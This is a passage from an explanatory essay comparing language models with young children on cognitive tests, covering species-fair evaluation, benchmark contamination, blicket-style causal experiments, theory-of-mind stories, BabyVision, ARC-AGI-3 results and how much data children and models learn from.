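The results also date quickly. No Claude model was tested, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, the Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2, so some of the gaps may have closed. Other vision networks, designed for the purpose, can already solve mental rotation problems, so the task is not beyond computers in general.

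### Babies who drop their toys

A low score can also be misleading because of the way the test was given. Psychologists distinguish competence (what a test-taker can do) from performance (what it does on a particular test). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed", although they know the correct form.

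Babies apparently expect unsupported objects to fall. When researchers show them a puppet show in which an object floats in the air, they stare at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface. Someone who only watched babies drop their favourite toys might conclude that they know nothing about gravity, but they may drop the toys because they have poor control of their hands.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference in ability is real. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may be only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language itself.

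Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be "species-fair" in the same way. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while a vision program may receive pictures that are sharp throughout. To compare how the two recognise objects, a researcher could blur the edges of the program's pictures. The program may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so the researcher could make people choose from the same list.

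### When the question gets in the way

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests whether the form of a question can hide a model's abilities, as it does with children. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the word. A test that required them to speak would miss what they know.

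Hu and Frank compared harder and easier ways of asking for the same knowledge. To find out whether a model knows English grammar, a researcher can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better. The model then has to understand the question and answer in the right form. A simpler method is to calculate the probability the model assigns to each sentence. In other tests, a model either had to produce the answer to a problem or only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people say at once that the coat costs $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

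Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. The more demanding methods generally produced lower scores, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This effect of size was statistically clear for analogies, grammar and predicting words, but not for problems like the one about the coat. The gap also narrowed as a single model went through more training. So if a small model fails a test and a larger one passes, the larger one may only be better at handling the way the question is asked. Hu and Frank stress that they don't regard a small model as a young child and a large one as an adult.

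Tan and colleagues met the same problem when they tried different wordings before their main test. In mathematics, where a guess is right about a quarter of the time, the smallest model in the Qwen family scored 28 per cent with the worst wording and 57 per cent with the best. In vocabulary, its scores ranged from 48 to 84 per cent. Anyone who converted those scores into mental ages would have given the same model quite different ages depending on the wording.

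### Biases in both directions

Crediting a system with a human ability on too little evidence has been a familiar error since ELIZA. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe the opposite error of holding a system to human standards without a good reason. They note that researchers often warn against inferring ability from a model's success, but much less often against inferring inability from its failure.

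An early study found that people were better than language models at choosing the right verb in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had been given.

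Models can also fail for lack of working space. A student who can't multiply two long numbers in her head may be able to do it on paper, and many models can solve some problems only if they write out intermediate steps. LEVANTE-bench limited the commercial models it tested to 2,048 tokens for each answer. That is plenty for naming a picture, but perhaps not for describing a solid shape and working out its rotation step by step. The limit could have lowered some scores, although a higher limit might not have helped.

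Such excuses can go too far, since someone determined to believe in a model's hidden ability can always think of another obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf propose to settle the matter by experiment, counting an obstacle only if it lowers performance and is unrelated to the ability in question. If the excuse is right, removing the obstacle should improve the result, as it did for the babies but not for Nim. Tan and colleagues tried various prompts for mental rotation, and three models trained specially for spatial reasoning, but none reliably beat chance. For the models they tested, all fairly small, this looks more like Nim's failure with grammar than a baby's clumsiness.

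Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it succeeds in an unfamiliar way. Claude adds two numbers by a method that no school teaches, but if it works for new numbers, Claude can add. A table of memorised sums wouldn't count as an ability to add, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't in it. By this standard, a model doesn't have to solve a child's puzzle as a child would, but its method has to work beyond the examples it has seen.

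An obvious objection is that human thought is the proper standard, since it is our only clear example of thinking in language and models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a place to start looking, but not as a condition that every intelligent system must meet. This seems right for questions about a model's level of intelligence. But the claim that a model learns as a child does is about method, so it isn't a bias to ask how the model learns.

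Critics can also overestimate people's abilities. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated view of human competence. This mistake is easy to make when saying "even a child could do it", because the child is usually imaginary. Real five-year-olds misunderstand instructions, lose interest and choose the wrong picture. LEVANTE-bench is useful partly because it compares models with answers that children actually gave.

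For everyday purposes, a chatbot's performance may matter more than its competence. If someone asks it to count the people in a photograph and it gets the number wrong, it doesn't help them that a better prompt would have produced the right answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against concluding too much from a single test, whether the model passes or fails. A person deciding whether to rely on a chatbot should test it with the kind of prompt they will actually use, while a researcher studying what the model can do should try several prompts.

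### Questions that were on the web

High scores need the same scrutiny as low ones. The makers of standard intelligence tests guard their questions, so Ohlsson and colleagues had to invent the examples they published. But many tests for AI are public, and the questions and answers may end up in a model's training data, which researchers call leakage or contamination. A child who has seen the answers has the same advantage, but few children could memorise several hundred of them.

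To use invented figures, suppose a model can really solve half the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It gets all of the memorised fifth right and half of the rest:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

Its score rises from 50 to 60 per cent, a difference that could easily equal a year or more of mental age on a children's test.

One remedy is to write new questions. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for Kosinski's later test. But new questions can still follow an old pattern. The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to familiar stories could make an earlier model fail.

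The LEVANTE questions are on GitHub, so some models may have seen them in training. Tan and colleagues don't consider this critical, because they were mainly interested in how closely models resemble children, not in how high they score. But leakage could affect the resemblance too. If a model has memorised the answer to a hard question about fractions, that question becomes easy for the model but stays hard for children, which would weaken the agreement between them. Leakage can't explain the models' failures in mental rotation, since seeing the answers beforehand could only have helped.

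### A toddler at the keyboard

A two-year-old would lose Turing's imitation game within seconds. She can't type and doesn't know what the game is, and even if a parent typed for her, her answers would give her away. GPT-4.5 has won a version of the game against adults, but few people would conclude from these results that GPT-4.5 has a mind and the toddler doesn't.

We can dismiss her result because we have so much other evidence about her. Her parents have seen her drag a chair across the kitchen to reach a biscuit, and look for a toy where she left it. We have much less other evidence about a chatbot, and most of it comes from more tests and from studies of its inner workings. As a result, it is tempting to treat each new score as decisive.

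A test can be unfair to a chatbot, just as the imitation game is unfair to a toddler. If a chatbot fails to rotate a shape in a picture, it may lack the ability, but the picture may also have been too small, or the chatbot may have had too little space to work out the answer. A researcher can find out by enlarging the picture, allowing more working space and asking again.

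## How do language models do on tests made for children?

Gopnik's view that four-year-olds are good at innovation and large models are terrible at it rests partly on experiments from 2023 that gave children and language models the same problems. The children's results still stand, but the models' results are out of date because few people still use those models. Newer models have taken some of the same tests, or similar ones, and several of the earlier failures have disappeared.

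### A plant pot for hot coffee

Suppose you have to hold a very hot cup of coffee without a sleeve, and you have a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent within reach. You could protect your hand by standing the cup inside the plant pot. The lid goes with coffee, but it won't keep your fingers off the cup.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, gave problems like this to 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. Each problem offered an object that people associate with the missing tool, an unlikely-looking object that would do the job, and an irrelevant one. Children chose the useful object 85.2 per cent of the time and adults 95.7 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent expected from guessing.

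The researchers also asked which object goes best with the usual tool. For the coffee sleeve, the answer is the lid. Anyone who always picks the most closely associated object will pass this question and fail the other, so asking both separates association from knowledge of how things work. Children scored 88.4 per cent on the association question and adults 84.9.

The models, which included GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, did almost as well as people at saying what goes together. They did much worse at finding a substitute, and for the hot coffee they chose the lid. DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from descriptions, drew familiar tools in use reasonably well but couldn't show how an unusual one would solve the problem. Yiu and colleagues concluded that finding a new use for something depends on seeing what makes a tool work, and that knowing which words tend to occur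 together is not enough.

Because the models saw the same objects in both versions, this is good evidence that those models relied on association, but poor evidence about language models in general. The subtitle is also limited to what models "cannot (yet)" do.

Anyone repeating the test today would need new problems. The coffee problem has been public since 2023, so a model that now answers "plant pot" may have learned the answer from its training data. Choosing from a list is also easier than noticing a pot on a windowsill and realising it could serve as a cup. Yiu and colleagues used a list because young children find it hard to make a tool from scratch, so the children's score of 85 per cent doesn't show that they would have thought of the answers without it.

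### LaMDA and the bright blue wig

A blicket detector is a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects on it. Psychologists call those objects blickets, a made-up word, so that children can't rely on what they've heard before. The machine may respond to any blicket or need a combination. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments in which even four-year-olds, left to play with an on-screen version, worked out which objects were blickets and used them to start the machine. Models from OpenAI and Google struggled to work out the rule when the researchers gave them the same evidence in words.

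In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) gave a wider set of children's tests to LaMDA, the Google model that had reminded Blake Lemoine of a seven- or eight-year-old. They turned 12 classic experiments into text, ran each ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant as good as a child's. On the blicket tests, LaMDA's average scores ranged from 0.44 to 1.12. The researchers had renamed the objects "zerpdas" because LaMDA cited published papers about blickets in early trials, and it then stated confidently that the zerpda was a bright blue wig.

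LaMDA did far better on social and moral questions, averaging 4.33, and got full marks for preferring a character who helps to one who hinders. This may explain part of Lemoine's impression, since conversation often calls for kindness but rarely for working out how a machine works. Kosoy and colleagues tested an older version of LaMDA that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the best models at the time could probably have scored higher.

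Both studies gave the models a description of evidence, while the children using the on-screen detector had chosen what to try. In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues let language models choose their own tests and found that the models, like human adults, more readily inferred that any single blicket would activate the machine than that it needed several at once. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) then compared models directly with people who could also choose their own tests.

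In their version, the objects that activate the machine are called "nexioms". A player has four objects, can test any combination as often as she likes, and stops when she thinks she knows the answer. She then says which objects are nexioms and whether the machine needs all of them or any one of them. The answer counts as fully correct only if both parts are right.

### From 32 possibilities to one

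Each of the four objects either is a nexiom or isn't, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible sets. Each set could go with either rule, so there are 32 hypotheses at the start. Samiei and colleagues measure the value of a test by how much it shortens this list:

information gain = log₂(N before / N after)

N is the number of hypotheses that fit the evidence so far. A test that halves N provides one bit of information, so cutting 32 hypotheses down to one takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

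Suppose A and B are the nexioms, and the machine lights up only when both are on it. You try A and B together first, and it lights up. Under the "any" rule, this result fits every set that contains A or B, which is 12 of the 16. Under the "all" rule, it fits only three sets (A alone, B alone, and A with B), because a nexiom left on the table would have kept the machine dark. So 15 of the 32 hypotheses remain, and the test provides log₂(32/15), or about 1.09 bits, of information.

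Next you try A by itself, and the machine stays dark. Nine of the 15 hypotheses predicted it would light up, so six remain and you gain log₂(15/6), or about 1.32 bits. Then you try B by itself, and the machine stays dark again. Only one of the six hypotheses, "A and B, both needed", predicted this, so you gain log₂(6/1), or about 2.58 bits. The three gains add up to five bits, apart from rounding.

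That took only three tests because the first guess was lucky. A cautious player might try each object by itself. If there are two nexioms and either one turns on the machine, these four tests identify both nexioms and the rule. If the machine needs both together, it stays dark in all four tests, and 13 of the 32 hypotheses remain. This is why the "all" rule is harder for both people and models to discover.

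The table gives the results for the 102 adults who chose their own tests, half of them under each rule, and for six models.

| | Solved, all nexioms needed | Solved, any nexiom enough | Average tests when solving the "all" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 13.8 |
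| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 solved 92 per cent of the harder trials and adults solved 67 per cent. Each model's 24 trials were six arrangements, each played four times with the randomness turned down, so its answers are less independent than those of 51 different people. Even so, this result is very different from the blue wig example.

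Samiei and colleagues stress that the models still lagged behind the best human explorers. But they selected those people partly for having completely correct answers, so no model could have beaten their accuracy. The number of tests needed is a more informative comparison. The six best adults needed 8.5 tests on average to discover an "all" rule, about two fewer than GPT-5, while successful adults overall needed slightly more than GPT-5. Fewer tests are not always better, since o4-mini used the fewest but usually got the answer wrong.

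The new human data come only from adults, so they don't show whether GPT-5 would beat a child. In earlier experiments, preschool children inferred "all" rules more readily than adults did, but everyone watched evidence that the experimenter had chosen. Under the "all" rule, 69 per cent of the adults who explored freely and chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who only watched someone else's tests. The children's advantage might therefore shrink or vanish in the new task. A four-year-old might also discover the rule and then have trouble with the written questions. The safe conclusion is that a language model can now do what adults do on the kind of machine that children explore.

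### Sally's marble and a transparent bag

Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? Most three-year-olds say the box, where the marble is. From about age four, children increasingly say the basket. To give this correct answer, a child has to distinguish what they know from what Sally believes.

GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on Kosinski's stories, which were variations on this. In one, a bag of popcorn has a label saying "chocolate", and a woman named Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. Early models correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic. The model he tested still predicted that Sam would expect chocolate, although she could see the popcorn.

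Kosoy and colleagues found a similar drop with LaMDA. It scored 3.74 out of 5 on the Sally and Anne story, with the characters renamed Rose and Eliza, and 2.49 on Ullman's variations. They also kept the control questions that psychologists ask children, and gave a score of zero for a wrong answer to any of them. The controls matter because a child who never noticed Anne moving the marble would also say that Sally will look in the basket, and would be right by accident.

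Ullman's changes show that a correct answer to a famous story may depend on familiarity with the story, but they don't show exactly what the model lacked. To get the transparent bag right, it had to keep track of Sam's beliefs and work out what a person can see through plastic. Kosoy and colleagues note that some of the variations called for perception and common sense. A model or a four-year-old might understand that people can be mistaken and still overlook that the bag is transparent. This is a reason to test children on the altered versions before saying that they would do better.

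The LEVANTE comparison of June 2026 gave children and models the same questions about beliefs and feelings. Larger models tended to choose the same answers as more able children, including the same wrong ones. These shared mistakes are stronger evidence than another high score on Sally's marble that models and children interpret the story in the same way. They don't establish that a model represents beliefs as a child does. Researchers could investigate this as they did with the Othello board, by changing the model's internal record of where Sally thinks the marble is and seeing whether its prediction changes.

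### Which bin gets the apple core?

In one problem, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured rubbish bins. A person follows each line with an eye or a finger. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the model that did best on this kind of problem in January 2026, described each route in words. It switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

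The puzzle is one of 388 in *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which based them on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The puzzles need very little language or general knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all of them, and the table compares their scores with those of the two best models on some of the tasks.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
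|---|---|---|---|
| Find the route through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count stacked blocks, including hidden ones | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find two identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Continue a pattern of rotations | 100% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

The comparison with children rests on much less evidence. Twenty children at each of the ages three, six, ten and twelve, all from one school, had 45 minutes to answer 20 questions from the full test. Most of the models did worse on these questions than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. The children never took the full test, so Gemini's score of 49.7 per cent on it can't be converted into an age. Not everything in the full test is easy, either, as the adults got 22 per cent of the questions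 about unfolded cubes wrong.

Chen, Xie and colleagues think the models fail because they turn pictures into something like words and then reason about the words. A description such as "it curves down and to the left" fits many lines, so the exact shape is lost. The scores give this explanation some support, because models did better where a short rule, such as "turn it a quarter of the way round", describes what happens.

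Relying on words can't be the only obstacle, because image generators also did badly when the researchers asked them to draw their answers on the picture, as a child would draw a path through a maze. The best of them, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3 per cent of a related set of questions right and solved none of the mazes.

These scores became outdated within months. *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's July announcement of a new model, lists results for models that could write and run Python programs while they worked on the pictures. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5 per cent, compared with 94.1 for the adults. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85.7.

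A model with Python can work on a picture puzzle by enlarging part of the picture, comparing two figures pixel by pixel, or searching a maze for an open path. Children use aids too, and a girl who traces a maze with her finger has still solved it. Using a program may not be the same ability as seeing the answer, but by Millière and Rathkopf's standard, an unfamiliar method counts as long as it works on pictures the model hasn't seen before.

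Chen, Xie and colleagues designed BabyVision to measure basic vision, but a program can find the way through a maze for a model that sees no better than before. On ZeroBench, another set of hard picture problems in Moonshot AI's list, Claude Fable 5's score doubled from 23 to 46 per cent when it could use Python. Some of the rise on BabyVision probably has the same cause. If you only want the apple core in the right bin, you won't mind how the model worked it out. The method matters more for a robot that has to catch a falling cup, because it won't have time to write a program.

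### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 computer games that Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives models no instructions, so they have to find out how each game works, as a child often does with a new toy. Adults tested the games, and there are no separate scores for children. But the designers relied only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some things pursue goals. Much of this seems to be in place in early childhood. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

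*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can take a handful of actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. An easy first level lets the player discover the basics, and later levels combine them in new ways.

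The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that the player completes, it is roughly:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the typical number of actions for people who completed the level, and a is the number the model used. If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Thinking does not lower the score, and later levels count for more.

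Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch, 0.50 per cent. The testers stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as a typical person. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would have scored about 4 per cent, so Opus 4.6 must have left most levels unfinished. By autumn the best models had almost perfect scores, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
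|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

A model that scores 100 per cent has done considerably better than the typical person tested, because h comes only from people who completed a level. The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two out of 14 finished another. Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent, ended in a complete solution.

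ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where things were, what they did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial that let it write programs, it built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added one for combat when it discovered how the guards behaved, and then added one for predicting their patrols. Writing programs for a game is quite different from standing a cup in a plant pot, but it is hard to describe what Astra did as picking the nearest familiar tool.

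Astra's score depended heavily on its memory. It scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own memory features, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had raised the same issue about GPT-5.6. It explains that the foundation prefers a simple set-up because this makes weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between models fairer. A comparison with people seems fairer with the better memory, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

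The games' visual format may also have contributed to the early failures. *DiG-bench* (2026) includes five games that follow the logic of five ARC games as closely as possible but use short strings of text instead of grids. On these, people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps they needed over Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on the original set. The text versions can't match the originals exactly, since some of the original puzzles are about space. The foundation had argued in March that reading the screen was not the limiting factor, because a specially written program around Opus 4.6 raised its score on one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but the same program left it at zero on another. A model may be able to read a grid with help and still take in information much better from text.

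Practice could also have helped. The foundation believes that developers had trained models on puzzles resembling its earlier tests, intentionally or not, because a Gemini model used the correct number codes for the colours without being told them. To prevent this, the foundation made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar games for training. A high score would then be weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it, because his definition counts practice against a system. A person who had played thousands of such games would also have an advantage.

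The scores also don't account for cost. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

### Which claims have expired?

Language models can now discover an unfamiliar rule by experiment, though it was fair to say in 2023 that they couldn't. GPT-5 did this with the nexiom machine, and GPT-6 did it in dozens of games that it had no instructions for. Models have been able to handle simple stories about false beliefs since GPT-4, at least in the standard form. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat three-year-olds on the short version of BabyVision, a vision test, but was still well behind six-year-olds. Later scores with Python don't show whether models have closed that gap without the help of programs.

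In the tool-choice test, models from 2023 chose the coffee lid. Later successes at mathematics or computer games don't show whether current models would do the same. Current models plan so well with unfamiliar objects on a screen that it would be surprising if they still chose the lid. Researchers could easily check by giving a few dozen new problems to these models and a class of five-year-olds.

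In the LEVANTE study, a direct comparison with children from 2026, the models failed most clearly at mental rotation, where they did little better than guessing. However, the study came before the strongest models of that autumn.

Some of these claims are still true of cheaper models, so someone who says that AI can't do what a child can may be right about the free chatbot on their phone. In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, five weeks after GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent. DeepSeek chat solved one of its 24 harder nexiom problems, while GPT-5 solved 22.

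None of these tests examines whether a model can find its own problems to work on, as a young child does. Each one gives the model a prepared problem and a short list of answers or permitted actions. ARC Prize says its own games also have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. A four-year-old in a kitchen, without being given a task, may notice a plant pot, wonder whether it would make a good hat, and find out that it is full of soil.

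## Do children and language models learn in the same way?

The four-year-old with the plant pot has heard at most about 50 million words, while developers train a current chatbot on trillions. Sample efficiency is how much a learner learns from a given amount of data, and by this measure children seem far ahead. How far ahead depends on what we count, and researchers still disagree about the reasons.

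### A million words a month

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by her fifth birthday. A child in a home with little talk may hear a tenth as many, or 6 million. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have heard or read 400 million words.

GPT-3, from 2020, learned from about 500 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion for V3, the model from which it made R1. That is about 11 trillion words:

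11,000,000,000,000 / 60,000,000 ≈ 180,000

V3 was therefore trained on as many words as 180,000 five-year-olds from talkative homes have heard in total. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, a person would need more than 900,000 years to hear all of V3's text.

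Frank points out that a child from a quiet home, who has heard a tenth as much speech as her neighbour, can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because V3 learned far more than any five-year-old knows, including several programming languages and a good deal of law. Frank adds that psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while engineers give models complex ones. But adults can pass many of the same tests as models, and even the keen reader has encountered less than a ten-thousandth as much text as V3.

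### Sixteen thousand hours of looking

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that words are the wrong thing to count. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Her optic nerves have some two million fibres, and he allows each about one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At about four bytes a token, V3's training text comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this count the child has received nearly twice as much data as the model. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

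However, the same number of bytes can carry very different amounts of information. A baby who stares at the nursery ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's estimate, enough to store about a billion words, but learns almost nothing after the first glance. Text carries much more information per byte because people have already chosen what was worth writing down.

A more serious objection to using this calculation to explain the gap in words is that blind children receive almost none of those bytes, yet they learn to speak fluently without hearing thousands of times more speech than other children. LeCun can fairly reply that they learn about the world by touch and hearing, and that he is mainly concerned with physical understanding, such as knowing how a cup will fall. But the amount of visual data still can't be what makes children so efficient at language.

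Frank considers three explanations, which could all be partly true. Evolution may have prepared the brain to expect objects, people and events. Children also learn words while seeing, touching and tasting what the words refer to. And much of the speech they hear comes from someone talking with them, often in simplified sentences. Researchers can test some of this by giving a model only as much data as a child gets.

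### Raising a model on a child's ration

Since 2023 the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge have invited teams to train the best model they can on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. Teams may choose their own text or use the organisers' collection of 100 million words. In that collection, 29 million words come from recorded conversations with children and 26 million from children's stories. Most of the rest come from film subtitles, simple encyclopaedia articles and adult conversation. The 2026 contest adds Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

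The main grammar test contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, and a model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90 per cent. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the 2025 entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. A model therefore seems able to learn most ordinary grammar from about as many words as a child encounters.

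Some rarer constructions are much harder. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front. A learner who had heard only simple sentences might move the first one instead and say, "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Both rules work for "The dog is hungry", so simple sentences can't show which is right. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from cases like this that children must be born with some knowledge of how grammar works.

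A model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of such constructions, but models trained on up to 50 million words did hardly better than chance on the questions themselves. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models do not refute Chomsky, although some researchers have said language models do. They also conclude that the models' failure does not prove him right, since another kind of learner might succeed without inborn grammar.

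Even this limit is generous, because the 2025 rules let a model go through its 100 million words ten times, while a child hears most sentences once, though she may go over some of them in memory.

The kind of text a language model is trained on matters surprisingly little. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on grammar as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text, though other studies have found some advantage for child-oriented text. We wouldn't expect a child to learn as well from hearing only Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may respond to something in speech that models can't detect, such as whether the speaker is the person who looks after them.

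Training on little text hurts reasoning more than grammar. *BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to turn 19 classic experiments with children into multiple-choice questions, 11 for each experiment. A model trained on 10 million words got 52.15 per cent right, and one trained on 100 million got 53.59 per cent, a difference of three answers out of 209.

Results for single experiments vary widely. The larger training set raised the score on physical cause and effect from 7 to 11 out of 11, but lowered the score on working out causal structure from 9 to 2. Someone guessing between two answers would get between 3 and 8 out of 11 about 93 per cent of the time, so much of this variation may be luck. The scores can't be converted into an age because no children answered these questions. But Dhole notes that most of the questions are trivial for the leading models, so small models probably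 lack something that training on much more text provides.

### Sam's camera and a thousand days of sound

A child also has something to look at while people talk. A boy called Sam wore a camera on his head for 61 hours in total between the ages of 6 and 25 months. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple neural network on images from the camera and a transcript of what people said.

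The recordings cover about 1 per cent of Sam's waking hours and contain some 250,000 words, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. If he heard words at the same rate during the rest of his waking hours, he heard about 25 million in those 19 months, or 1.3 million a month, which is close to Frank's estimate for a talkative home.

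One part of the network turned each picture into a vector, and another did the same for the words. Training moved the two vectors closer together when the picture and the words came from the same moment, and further apart when they didn't. As a result, the vector for "ball" ended up near those for pictures of balls. The network was then tested on choosing which of four pictures matched a word. PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* reports that it was right 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 concepts. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The network's score was close to that of CLIP, which had learned from vastly more pictures.

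Association alone can therefore connect some words to things, without any built-in knowledge of language. But the network received written words, which were already separated from one another. Sam also helped by turning his head, and with it the camera, towards whatever interested him. The network might have learned less from a camera fixed to the kitchen wall.

Uri Hasson's team at Princeton University used much fuller recordings, covering eight children's first thousand days. In *The Richness of Experience*, the team trained a separate program on each child's recordings. The Russian-language *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) describes how the programs learned. They received sound in 20-millisecond pieces, with no transcript, and learned to predict what came next. Each program went through its child's days in order and repeated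 the day's recordings every evening, to roughly imitate what sleep does for memory.

The programs took about a simulated year to learn the sounds of English. They then built vocabularies of several thousand words at nearly the same pace as the children. Programs that received only part of the recordings learned far fewer words, and those without the evening repetition learned poorly even when they received plenty of recordings.

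This is the best evidence so far that a network can learn words from a child's own experience at roughly a child's speed. It doesn't show that the network has learned what the words mean, since a program trained only on audio can learn the sound of "spoon" without connecting it to spoons.

Standard language models may differ more from children. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children learn more new words from the same amount of speech as they go on, and that language models do not. If both findings hold up, the difference may come partly from how people train language models, and not only from the models being neural networks.

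### Six more dinners

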